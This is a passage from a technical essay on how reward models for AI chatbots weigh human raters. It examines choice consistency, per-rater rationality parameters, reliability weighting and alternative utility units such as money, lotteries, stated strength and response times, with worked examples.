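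*Using a Factorial Survey to Estimate the Relative Importance of Well-Being Dimensions* uses a survey in which older people in Flanders rated descriptions of other people's lives. It counts a rating as inconsistent if it falls far from the statistical model's prediction. People with monthly incomes of at least €2,000 were more consistent than those with less than €1,500. The oldest participants took longer but were no less consistent, which differs from the Dutch result. People with long-term health problems were less consistent in one wave of the survey but not in others. This measure of consistency doesn't measure how much people care, and it has the weakness that Hess and Train identified, because someone who cares about a feature that the model leaves out will look erratic.

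In *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, 70 people were interviewed as they thought aloud while making choices about a childhood vaccine or prostate-cancer screening. Many couldn't repeat the definitions of the risks they had just read. Sixteen repeatedly mentioned fewer than three features when explaining their choices, and this was more common among people with less education or lower literacy. These results suggest that the task is harder for some people, who may still care as much as anyone about, for example, whether a vaccine is safe. The interviews didn't measure the noise in their choices.

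Some researchers estimate a separate noise scale for each group from the choices themselves. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, show with two experiments that the reported numbers change with arbitrary decisions about which quantity to fix, and they give examples of papers that misread the results. Hess and Stathopoulos (2013), in *Linking response quality to survey engagement*, warn that the usual models can't separate differences in noise from differences in taste. They instead treat engagement with the survey as a hidden quantity, infer it from several indicators, and link it to the noise in people's choices. This engagement concerns the survey rather than its subject, so a nurse who rushes through a questionnaire after a night shift may still care a great deal about how hospitals work.

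The same problem affects the simpler checks. If less educated people change their answer to a repeated question more often, their choices may be noisier, or they may be closer to indifferent between the two options.

### Which groups would gain weight

If developers took consistency as a sign of caring more, people with higher incomes and more education would most clearly benefit. Both groups chose more consistently in the Dutch experiment, as did more educated people in the Swiss survey and people with higher incomes in the Flemish survey. People with higher health literacy would probably benefit on medical questions. The evidence on age and sex is mixed. Women were slightly less consistent than men in the Dutch experiment but more consistent in some choice surveys.

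A small difference in consistency could affect how much each group's preferences count. Suppose better-educated raters repeat 80% of their answers and less educated raters repeat 70%. If both groups care equally, adding up their utilities in noise units would give each better-educated rater 38% more weight. Pooled training on an isolated pair would give them about 22% more, because it compresses large differences in utility. These percentages are illustrative, because none of the studies measured how often people in each group repeat a choice between two AI responses. In PluriHarms, the study closest to that setting, neither education nor income predicted the inconsistency ratio.

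Richer and better-educated people seem to choose more consistently. The evidence for this is moderately strong and comes from several countries and kinds of task, but the differences are small, and they could be smaller or larger when people compare AI responses. There is only very weak evidence that these people are more consistent *because they care more*. The only link between consistency and an independent measure of caring comes from research on political attitudes, and it doesn't concern income or education. Literacy, numeracy and practice with forms and graphs are a simpler explanation.

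In health care, the less consistent raters could be the ones who care more. People with low health literacy were more likely to fail the Swiss consistency check, and they may also be the people who most need a chatbot to explain a diagnosis clearly. A reward model that shrinks their preferences would give less weight to clear explanations where they matter most.

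## When consistent raters should count for more

A developer could have a good reason to give consistent raters more influence, even if they don't care more than other raters. If a question has a right answer, consistent raters may be more likely to know it. A reliability weight gives them extra influence because their answers are better evidence of what the right answer is. The same formula appears in JND utilitarianism, where it determines how much each person's interests count, and a developer can easily mistake one use for the other.

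### Judging a shared fact

Suppose several raters judge whether a piece of code runs. Before they answer, both possibilities are equally likely. Rater $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and the raters make their errors independently. Let $v_i$ be $+1$ if rater $i$ thinks the code runs and $-1$ otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each "yes" multiplies the odds that the code runs by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each "no" divides them by it. Taking logarithms gives

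$$\log\frac{P(\text{runs})}{P(\text{fails})}=\sum_i v_i\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The best rule is therefore a vote in which each rater's weight is the log-odds of being right. If Ana is right 90% of the time, her weight is $\log 9$, or 2.20. If Ben is right 60% of the time, his is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. It takes six raters like Ben to outvote Ana. A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

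With Ana and four raters like Ben, a simple majority is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote always matches Ana's choice, so it is right 90% of the time. Less accurate raters are still useful in large numbers, since a majority of 101 raters like Ben is right about 98% of the time.

The formula requires each rater's accuracy, and consistency is a poor substitute because a rater can make the same mistake every time. If most raters share the mistake, their errors aren't independent, and agreeing with the majority doesn't indicate accuracy either. Horter and colleagues studied this with questions that trigger known biases, like the one about Linda the bank teller. They simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times in four, and had a language model judge how likely each label was to reflect a bias. Training then gave less influence to the labels judged more likely to be biased.

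The resulting model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after ordinary training on the same labels. The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. The method beat ordinary training by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point on the four where the judge's accuracy was below 55%.

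### The same weight for conflicting interests

If two answers differ in quality by $q$, a rater $i$ who follows the Bradley–Terry model with noise scale $s_i$ has log-odds of $q/s_i$ of picking the better one. Reliability weights are therefore proportional to $1/s_i$, which is also the weight that JND utilitarianism gives to a person's utility.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a chatbot and care equally about the length of its answers. Ana wants short answers and Ben wants long ones. She picks the answer she wants 90% of the time and he picks his 60%, so the formula again gives her 5.4 times his weight. Ben could accept this weight for the code, because he wants to know whether it runs and Ana is more likely to be right. He has no such reason to accept it for length, because Ana's choices aren't evidence about what length suits him.

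Ben's noise makes it harder to find out what he wants. Suppose the developer knows that Ben has a utility gap of size $g$ but not which length he prefers. After he chooses the long answer once, there is a 60% chance that he prefers it, so his expected gain from getting it is $0.6g-0.4g=0.2g$. A single choice by Ana implies an expected gain of $0.8g$. If each of them has answered only once, it is reasonable to give her label four times the weight of his.

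But the reason for the extra weight disappears as the labels accumulate. If Ben picks the long answer in 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the odds that he prefers it are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1, and his expected gain is over $0.999g$. He should then count as much as Ana, but the sum in noise units would still give her 5.4 times his weight, however many times he answered.

### Models that give each rater a rationality parameter

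Some reward-learning methods estimate reliability from the choices themselves. They give each rater $j$ a rationality parameter $\beta_j$, which multiplies a reward that everyone shares:

$$P_j(x \text{ over } y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta_j\,[r(x)-r(y)]\right)}.$$

A higher $\beta_j$ means more consistent choices, so $\beta_j$ corresponds to $1/s_j$. The developer usually estimates the reward and the parameters together by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

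The shared reward makes it possible to identify $\beta_j$. Ana and Ben face the same reward gap, so the ratio of their log-odds equals the ratio of their parameters. If Ana picks $x$ 90% of the time and Ben picks it 60% of the time, her $\beta$ is 5.4 times his. The model predicts the same ratio for every other pair. For example, on a pair where Ana picks the better response 75% of the time, Ben should pick it 55% of the time. Only the overall scale is undetermined, and the developer can set it by fixing one rater's $\beta$ at 1.

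When raters can care by different amounts, their choices no longer identify how consistent each rater is. If rater $j$'s utility is $c_j r$, the choices depend only on the product $\beta_j c_j$, so Ana might be 5.4 times as consistent as Ben or care 5.4 times as much. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person their own costs and their own $\beta$, so its estimation procedure returns the costs multiplied by $\beta$.

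Assuming a shared reward makes sense for code, but for matters of taste it means treating disagreement as error. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* allows $\beta$ to be negative, and describes raters with a zero or negative value as "non-expert or even adversarial". Suppose most raters like jokes and Dan doesn't. If his fitted $\beta$ is negative, then whenever he picks a plain answer over a joke, training treats his choice as evidence that the joke is *better*. Requiring $\beta$ to be at least zero would push his value towards zero, so his choices would have little or no effect. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say the central challenge is deciding what to estimate, for instance an average utility or a separate one for each group.

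Rationality models can also increase the advantage that consistent raters already have. Suppose the developer estimates $\beta$ from questions on which Ana and Ben agree, and they then have equally strong but opposite preferences on a new pair. In ordinary pooled training, Ana's labels have four times the net effect of Ben's, because her choice probability is 0.4 away from one half and his is only 0.1 away. Training with rationality parameters also multiplies each label's effect by the rater's $\beta$, so near a reward gap of zero her advantage becomes about 22 to 1. This weighting is right for a question of fact, where Ana's labels are correct more often and each one is also better evidence. In a conflict of interests, it favours Ana even more than JND utilitarianism does.

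### Rationality that depends on the topic or the rater's traits

Someone may be a good judge of code and a poor judge of poetry, so Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let $\beta$ vary by topic. They applied the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with the annotators in 14 groups and the questions in 22 topics. To identify the parameters, they set $\beta$ to 1 for every group on the first topic. Under a shared reward, fixing one group's value would be enough to set the scale. Fixing all 14 also assumes that the groups are equally consistent on that topic, which could be false.

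Their method uses $\beta$, a rater's consistency, to decide which rater to ask. If a rater picks the better response with probability $p$, the information one label gives about the size of the reward gap is proportional to $\beta^2p(1-p)$. For a gap of 1, this is 0.20 at $\beta=1$ and 0.44 at $\beta=2.4$, but only 0.005 at $\beta=10$, because the rater picks the better response almost every time and the labels show little beyond the order. Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent rater is not always the most informative.

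The practical gains were small. Each reward model was trained with 5,000 labels, then used to choose among existing responses that people had scored out of 100. The chosen responses averaged 69.7 when the method selected both raters and comparisons, and 68.7 when it selected both at random. Selecting only the raters raised the average by 0.6 points when the method chose 50 labels at a time, and lowered it by 0.2 when it chose 100. This test treats a person's score as the true quality of a response, so it can't show whether the method is fair to people who want different things.

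*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* instead makes $\beta$ depend on the rater's traits, such as age, education and location. Its algorithm alternates between improving the reward and improving the rationality model, holding the other fixed each time. One trait has a fixed coefficient, which sets the overall scale.

In the PRISM data, the estimated $\beta$ was 0.28 higher for raters aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group. It was 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models and 0.16 higher for people in the United States, but only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers. The paper interprets these as differences in rationality. They could equally mean that some groups care more about the responses, or that their tastes are closer to the shared reward. A group that supplies many of the labels helps to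 determine that reward. The age result is also the opposite of the one in the Dutch budget experiment, in which older people chose less consistently.

The more freely $\beta$ can vary, the less the size of a reward gap means. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that if every pair can have its own $\beta$, any scores that put each pair in the right order can fit the choice probabilities exactly. Suppose $x$ beats $y$ 90% of the time and $y$ beats $w$ 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is 1 for both pairs, the gaps must be 2.20 and 0.41. If each pair has its own $\beta$, the gaps could be 1 and 1, or 1 and 1,000.

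### Adjusting each rater's scores

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for differences between raters without treating them as errors. The method, whose name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, uses scores from 0 to 100 instead of comparisons. It predicts that rater $j$ will give a response with shared reward $r$ a score of

$$a_j r+b_j.$$

The offset $b_j$ is high for generous raters, and the slope $a_j$ is large for raters whose scores rise steeply with the reward. Because estimates from a few scores are unreliable, the method pulls each rater's slope towards the population average:

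$$a_j^{\text{shrunk}}=\omega_j\hat a_j+(1-\omega_j)\bar a, \qquad \omega_j=\frac{V_a}{V_a+V_j}.$$

Here $\hat a_j$ is the slope estimated from the rater's own scores, $\bar a$ is the average slope, $V_a$ is the variance of true slopes across raters, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of $\hat a_j$. If $V_j$ is four times $V_a$, the rater's own scores get 20% of the weight. $V_j$ falls as the rater gives more scores, and when it is a quarter of $V_a$, those scores get 80% of the weight. The method treats offsets the same way.

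For 1,394 PRISM raters, shrinkage reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6%, from 25.5 points to 23.3. On PluriHarms it reduced the error by 9.7%. Most of the gain on PRISM came from the offsets, since shrinking them alone reduced the error by 7.5% and shrinking the slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%. Offsets cancel when two responses are compared, and a positive slope changes the gap between the responses but not their order. The method therefore predicted the same 68.3% of comparisons correctly with or without shrinkage.

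The adjustment made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj warns that it shrinks estimates most for raters with few scores, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. In a test on ratings of coherence, the method reduced the error by 42% with one language model but more than doubled it with two others.

Demographic traits were a poor substitute for individual estimates. Of six traits, only gender had an effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. It is therefore hard to justify basing a rater's weight on their age or location. Estimating each rater's slope doesn't show how much they care either, because someone with a steep slope may just use a wider range of numbers.

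### Questions that mix facts and interests

Many comparisons involve both a fact and an interest. In these cases, it helps to ask whether the less consistent rater, knowing their own error rate, would want the more consistent one to decide.

Most patients would want a doctor to overrule them about whether a dose is safe. They would have less reason to defer on how bluntly a chatbot should describe a poor prognosis, or on whether an explanation is clear to them. If a developer asks only which answer is better overall and weights doctors by their medical accuracy, the doctors' taste for technical language also gets extra weight. The developer can avoid this by asking about accuracy and clarity separately and giving doctors extra weight only on accuracy.

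Whether a greeting is too casual for a business letter in Japan depends largely on Japanese customs, so raters who know those customs should count for more. But there is no shared fact about how formal a chatbot should be with everyone. A rationality model fitted to raters from several countries could misclassify differences in custom as noise.

Raters can be right or wrong about whether a political summary reports each party's policies correctly, but whether the summary is fair is much more disputed. A partisan who always picks the version that flatters their own side is very consistent, while someone who sees merit in both versions may waver. Weighting raters by consistency would favour the partisan, and weighting them by agreement with other raters would favour whichever side has more raters, so neither method measures fairness.

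A rater who predicts what users will like is making a factual judgment, even though it concerns other people's interests. The developer can check the predictions against users' own choices and give accurate raters more weight, but this doesn't resolve conflicts between users. If 70% of users want short answers, a rater who is asked what most users want should say "short" every time, and the data won't record what the other 30% want. The developer has to ask raters what share of users want each answer, or ask the users directly, and then decide how to weigh the conflicting preferences.

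### Whether to drop inconsistent raters

Some developers may prefer to remove inconsistent raters, which can work well for questions of fact. In the earlier example, dropping the four raters like Ben raises the accuracy of a simple majority from 79% to 90%. The ideal weights would do equally well, but the developer may not know them. But dropping 101 such raters and relying on Ana alone would be a mistake, since together they are more accurate than she is.

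For matters of taste, the argument for dropping inconsistent raters is that many of them have no real preference, and ignoring someone who doesn't mind which response wins does them no harm. This assumes that inconsistency shows indifference, or at least that inconsistent raters want the same things on average as the raters who remain.

Opponents of filtering can reply that raters with a lot at stake may still waver, because the text is hard to read or the choice involves a painful conflict. Removing them also changes whose preferences the data represent. In PluriHarms, for example, the more consistent half of the annotators were also the stricter half. But keeping inconsistent raters helps them only if their choices reflect what they want at least slightly. If Ben clicks entirely at random, his labels support both sides equally and do nothing for his interests.

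A developer can test these assumptions by asking a sample of the inconsistent raters again, with more time, better pay and fewer comparisons. If their careful answers match those of the other raters, filtering does little harm. If they consistently want something else, the developer should try to measure their preferences better rather than discard them. This can be expensive, because identifying the preferred response in a pair with 95% reliability takes about 65 independent choices from a rater like Ben but only three from one like Ana.

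An easier option is to drop the unreliable raters and give extra weight to the remaining members of their group. If half of the less educated raters fail a consistency check, each of the others could count double. This preserves the group's share of the vote, but it represents the whole group only if the raters who passed have similar preferences to those who failed.

### Dividing out the noise scale

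The noise unit already shrinks noisy raters' preferences, and dropping or down-weighting those raters strengthens that effect. To reverse it, a developer might fit a separate reward to each person and divide it by that person's estimated $\beta$. For the pair in which Ana chooses one response 90% of the time and Ben chooses it 60% of the time, the fitted gaps of 2.20 and 0.41 would then become equal.

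This correction assumes, as the estimate of $\beta$ does, that everyone has the same reward and so cares equally. If Ana cares 5.4 times as much as Ben and their choices are equally noisy, dividing by $\beta$ removes a real difference between them. Leaving the fitted rewards uncorrected assumes instead that one noise unit matters equally to everyone. More comparisons of the same kind can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, so the developer needs other evidence of how much people care, such as what they would give up to get the response they prefer.

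## Measuring utility in other units

Evidence of how much people care must be expressed in some unit, and economists and machine-learning researchers have tried several. To compare them, suppose that on a common scale the developer can't see, Ana values response $x$ 1 unit more than $y$, and Ben values $y$ 1 unit more than $x$. Each places a blank reply, $w$, 1 unit below the response they like less. Ana's noise scale is 0.25 and Ben's is 1, so in noise units her gap between $x$ and $y$ is 4 and his is 1. Because they care equally, a unit that measured caring correctly would produce a tie between $x$ and $y$.

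| Unit | What it treats as equal between people | Data it needs | Who gains weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | One just noticeable difference | Comparisons, with a record of who made them | Consistent choosers |
| Money | One dollar | Choices that involve payments, or stated amounts | People to whom a dollar matters little |
| Range | The step from a person's worst option to their best | Choices between lotteries | People with little at stake overall |
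| Variance | One standard deviation of a person's utilities | Lotteries, amounts or ratings | People whose utilities vary little |
| Rating step | A label such as "much better" | Stated strength of preference | People who use strong words |
| Response time | The gap that produces an answer at a given speed | Timed choices | Fast readers and hasty choosers |

### Money

Econometricians usually convert utility into money. They give each option a price, fit a choice model, and divide the coefficient of every other attribute by the price coefficient. The price coefficient reflects the marginal utility of income, which is the utility a person gains from an extra dollar.

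Suppose Ana is richer than Ben, so that an extra dollar adds 1 to her utility and 2 to his. The developer offers each of them small payments to accept the response they like less. In noise units, the fitted model gives Ana 4 for her preferred response and 4 for each dollar, so she would give up \$1.00 to get it. It gives Ben 1 for his preferred response and 2 for each dollar, so he would give up \$0.50. Dividing the value of the response by the value of a dollar cancels the noise scale, so Ana no longer has an advantage from choosing consistently. She has a different advantage because a dollar is worth more to Ben, and the total favors $x$ by \$0.50.

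Legal Planet's *Equity Weighting* (2022) calls decisions based on willingness to pay "voting with dollars" and reports estimates that a dollar is worth thirteen times as much to a poor person as to a rich one. At that ratio, a poor person who cared as much about a response as a rich person did would offer less than 8 cents for every dollar the rich person offered.

The usual remedy is to give poorer people's dollars more weight. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), analysts could calculate the right weights if they knew people's relative marginal utilities of income. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, call such weights "utility-weights". Doubling the weight on Ben's dollars would restore the tie, but the developer would first have to know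 that a dollar matters twice as much to Ben as to Ana, which is already an interpersonal comparison. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, describes the weights as reflecting differences between people in how income affects their wellbeing.

People who barely respond to prices cause a further problem. If an extra dollar adds only 0.01 to someone's utility, they would pay \$100 for a response that Ana would pay \$1 for, and a few such people could largely determine the total. *Utility models*, part of the documentation for a choice-modelling program, warns that dividing a normally distributed taste by a log-normal price coefficient produces a strange distribution with large tails. Modellers can avoid this by assuming a distribution for willingness to pay directly. That changes the assumption about how many people would pay extreme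 amounts, but it doesn't change what a dollar means.

### Lotteries and equal ranges

Choices between lotteries can also remove the noise scale. The developer could offer Ana either $y$ for certain or a lottery between $x$ and the blank reply, $w$. When the chance of $x$ is 50%, the two offers are worth the same to her, so she picks each half the time, however noisy her choices are. This shows that $y$ is halfway between $x$ and $w$ on her scale. The same test shows that $x$ is halfway between $y$ and $w$ on Ben's scale. If Ben is also four times as noisy as Ana when he chooses between lotteries, the developer needs sixteen times as many answers from him to find his halfway point as precisely as hers.

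Lotteries measure only the ratios between one person's utility gaps, so the developer needs a rule for comparing people. A common rule sets everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. Ana and Ben then both have a gap of one half between $x$ and $y$, and they tie. But the rule gives the same range to someone who hardly cares which of the three responses wins as to someone who cares a great deal, which is why Bergström rejected it.

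The range also depends on which options are available. If a fourth response insults Ben's religion, it might give him a utility 3 below that of $x$, while Ana finds it only as bad as the blank reply. Adding it doubles Ben's range from 2 to 4, so his gap between $x$ and $y$ on the 0-to-1 scale shrinks to one quarter. Now $x$ wins, even though neither of them would ever choose the insulting response. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the 0-to-1 rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this dependence.

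Gonczarowski and Segev derive another rule from six axioms, which include treating everyone alike and scoring a lottery by the average score of its outcomes. Their unit is each person's range over the Pareto frontier, the set of options and lotteries from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Ana and Ben both prefer $x$ and $y$ to the other two responses, so the frontier contains only $x$, $y$ and the lotteries between them. Both ranges are 1, so $x$ and $y$ tie whether or not the insulting response is available.

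Dividing each person's utilities by their range solves Arrow's problem but makes the rule insensitive to how much people care. When two people disagree about two responses and nothing else is on the frontier, the rule always produces a tie. If Ben cared ten times as much as Ana, his range would be ten times as large, and the division would remove the difference.

### Equal variance

A developer could instead divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum did with the amounts their labelers stated. With $x$, $y$ and $w$, Ana and Ben both have a standard deviation of 0.82, so they get equal weight. Adding the insulting response raises Ben's to 1.48 but Ana's only to 0.83, which gives her 1.8 times his weight. Copies of a response can change the standard deviation, though not the range, so if the data then contain ten copies of the blank reply instead of one,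 her weight falls to 1.4 times his, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Noise can also affect the weights through the variance of the scores. Suppose Ana and Ben each score many responses once. They value a third of the responses as much as $x$, a third as much as $y$ and a third as much as $w$, and each score is the person's utility plus a Gumbel error with that person's usual noise scale. The errors raise the standard deviation of the scores from 0.82 to about 0.88 for Ana and 1.52 for Ben. Dividing by these standard deviations gives Ana 1.7 times Ben's weight. To avoid this, the developer would need repeated scores, so that they could subtract the variation between a person's scores for one response from the variation between responses.

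### Stated strength of preference

Developers can simply ask raters how strongly they prefer one response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators judge most pairs as "slightly better" (1), "better" (2) or "much better" (3) in one direction or the other. They then compared three ways to train a reward model on the results. Let $R$ be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other, and let $m$ be the stated strength. The losses for one comparison are

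$$-\log\sigma(R), \qquad -\log\sigma(R-m), \qquad -m\log\sigma(R).$$

The first is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second, the margin loss, stays large until the reward gap is well above $m$. The third, the scaled loss, counts a "much better" judgment as three ordinary comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank pairs of responses correctly, models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7 with the ordinary loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss.

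None of this shows that one person's "much better" equals another's. The annotators' raw answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by averaging the three most similar answers and removing the pairs on which annotators disagreed most or had no clear overall preference. This filtering makes sense if annotators share a standard of quality, but it also removes many of the cases where people want different things.

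Neither of the new losses removes the effect of choice noise. Suppose Ana and Ben label $x$ and $y$ equally often and always say "better", even when Ben picks the response he likes less. Under ordinary training, $x$ leads by 0.51. The scaled loss gives the same lead because every comparison has the same weight, while the margin loss increases it to 1.66. If Ana is reserved and always says "slightly better", while Ben always says "much better", $y$ leads by 0.21 under the scaled loss. Ben's stronger wording more than offsets the noise in his choices, although he cares as much as before.

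In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose giving the labels a numerical meaning. Their suggested instructions define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population thinks the response is better. This would help annotators use the label in the same way, but it turns the rating back into a choice frequency. A reward model trained on that label fits a gap of $\log 3$, or 1.10, which is one JND for the pooled population. An annotator who follows the instructions is also predicting other people's choices, so someone who cares intensely about a difference that divides the public evenly should report no difference.

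### Response times

People usually choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this in *Time Will Tell* (working paper 2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) to learn about preferences without assuming a particular shape for the noise.

Choice frequencies alone can be misleading if the noise is lopsided. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person whose attitude to risk varies takes a guaranteed payment of 1 over a 5% chance of 20 in 60% of choices, yet the gamble has the higher average utility because the person sometimes prefers it much more strongly. People should choose faster when their preference is stronger, so response times can reveal that strength. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if, by every point in time, someone has chosen $x$ at least as often as $y$, then $x$ has at least as high an average utility,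 provided that utility gaps of equal size lead to equal response times whichever option is better.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also measure the size of a utility gap. Suppose that Ana and Ben both take $10/h$ seconds to answer when their momentary utility gap, including noise, is $h$. Ana's momentary gap in favour of $x$ varies symmetrically around 1. It falls below 0 in 1.8% of comparisons, when she picks $y$, so it also exceeds 2 in 1.8%. Those are her fastest choices of $x$, and the slowest of them takes $10/2 = 5$ seconds. Ben's momentary gap in favour of $y$ also varies symmetrically around 1, but it falls below 0 in 26.9% of comparisons and exceeds 2 in another 26.9%. The slowest of his choices above 2 also takes 5 seconds, which correctly indicates that Ana and Ben care equally, even though their choice frequencies are very different.

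The result requires both raters to have the same relationship between gap and speed. If Ben reads more slowly and takes $20/h$ seconds, his figure is 10 seconds, and he seems to care half as much as Ana. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, show that timed choices reveal the distribution of utility gaps only in combination with the function that converts gaps into times. Some conclusions need only weak assumptions about that function. For example, they tested whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer, which is an assumption behind giving more weight to poorer people's dollars, and existing survey data did not reject it. Comparing the sizes of Ana's and Ben's gaps requires much stronger assumptions.

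#### Caution reverses the comparison

Haste can cause the opposite error. In the drift-diffusion model, Ana's noise scale could be lower because she waits for more evidence before choosing. If her decision boundary is 2 and Ben's is 0.5, she chooses her preferred response 96.4 percentage points more often than the other and takes 1.93 units of time on average. Ben's figures are 46.2 points and 0.23 units.

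In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) train reward models using the fact that the reward gap equals the first of these quantities divided by the second when the boundary is 1. Applied to each rater separately, this formula gives 0.5 for Ana and 2 for Ben, so Ben seems to care four times as much as Ana, the reverse of the result from choices alone. Multiplying each person's gap in noise units by that person's ratio of the two quantities cancels the boundary and gives 2 for both. But this correction assumes that Ana and Ben are equally good at turning a difference in value into evidence.

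Sawarni and colleagues assume one reward function for everyone, so they don't aim to compare people. Their method addresses near-unanimous choices, which keep getting faster as the gap in reward between the options grows. For linear rewards, they prove that the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the reward when a developer uses only choices, but polynomially when response times are added.

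#### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid comparing one annotator's speed with another's. Their method sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to reproduce the order. If an annotator made two comparisons, and the model assigns a gap of $a$ to the faster one and $b$ to the slower one, the probability of the observed ranking is

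$$\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b+1}\cdot\frac{e^b}{e^b+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison always comes last, so training also favours positive gaps. The probability is 49% with $a=2$ and $b=1$ but 22% with the gaps reversed, so training tends to give faster choices larger gaps. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

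In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry in accuracy and in recovering utility gaps. Real response times worked poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged AI responses, with four judgments per comparison. They suggest the times were uninformative because workers also had to rate the strength of their preference and explain it. Ranking comparisons by stated strength instead of response time gave an accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test 0.6 percentage points above Bradley–Terry's, a difference that could easily be chance. Ranking them by how many annotators agreed gave an accuracy 3.0 points above Bradley–Terry's.

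So the most successful signal was again how often people make the same choice. The test measures only whether the reward model predicts the better response, not whether any of these signals weighs people fairly. ResponseRank doesn't provide a common unit either. Doubling all of Ben's times leaves his ranking unchanged, so he isn't penalized for reading slowly, but doubling how much he cares about everything also leaves it unchanged.

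### A standard outside the people

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a unit in the options instead of in the people. They start with a family of transformations of outcomes, $\varphi_t$, where $t$ is the size of the change. "Add $t$ dollars" is one such family. The changes must add up, so that applying $\varphi_2$ and then $\varphi_3$ has the same effect as $\varphi_5$. Utilities are comparable if a single family satisfies

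$$u_i(\varphi_t(x))=u_i(x)+t$$

for every person $i$, every outcome $x$ and every feasible $t$. The same change to an outcome then adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that such utilities measure what people feel. Their test shows when a planner can consistently treat the numbers as having a common unit.

Dollars pass the test if getting richer doesn't change how much anyone would pay for a response. Then an extra dollar adds exactly 1 to everyone's utility in dollars, and $x$ wins by 50 cents. Waiting time can pass too. Suppose a minute's wait lowers Ana's utility by 0.5 units and Ben's by 0.25, perhaps because she is busier. She would wait two minutes for her preferred response and he would wait four, so $y$ wins by two minutes. Both units are outside standards, but dollars give more weight to people with money and minutes to people with time to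 spare.

Some familiar money measures don't make utilities comparable across households. Economists often express a household's utility as the amount it would need to spend, at fixed reference prices, to be equally well off. Caradonna and Raines give an example with three households and two tax changes that raise the same revenue. The sum of these amounts favours one tax change, but no common transformation adds equally to all three households' amounts. Taking logarithms makes the utilities comparable, because increasing all consumption by the same proportion adds equally to each household's logarithm. The sum of the logarithms favours the other tax change.

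#### Why choice noise is different

The size of a JND depends on the person choosing. To improve things by one JND for both Ana and Ben, the developer has to know how noisy each person's choices are, whereas adding a dollar requires no information about either of them.

The developer could still search for a change that adds the same number of noise units for Ana and Ben. Suppose that a model gives each of the three responses with some probability. If the developer moves 10 percentage points from the blank reply to $y$, and 4 from $x$ to $y$, this adds 0.24 noise units for each of them. In this formal sense, their utilities in noise units are comparable. But if Ben is less tired tomorrow and his noise scale falls to 0.5, the same change no longer adds equally for both. The developer would have to move 10 points from the blank reply to $y$ and leave $x$ alone. The supposed outside standard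 has changed with Ben's noise, even though the responses and how much he values them have not.

### More than one admissible unit

More than one genuine outside standard may pass the same test. In a lottery over the three responses, shifting probability from the blank reply to $x$ benefits both raters, and so does shifting it to $y$ or to an equal mixture of $x$ and $y$. The table uses each shift in turn as the unit. The second and third columns give the utility each rater would gain from a complete shift, and the last two give that rater's utility gap between $x$ and $y$ divided by that gain.

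| Shift from the blank reply to | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Ana's gap | Ben's gap | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | $y$ |
| $y$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | $x$ |
| $x$ or $y$, equally often | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |

When the unit of utility is a shift towards $x$, $x$ loses, because Ana gains more from that shift and her other gains are small relative to it.

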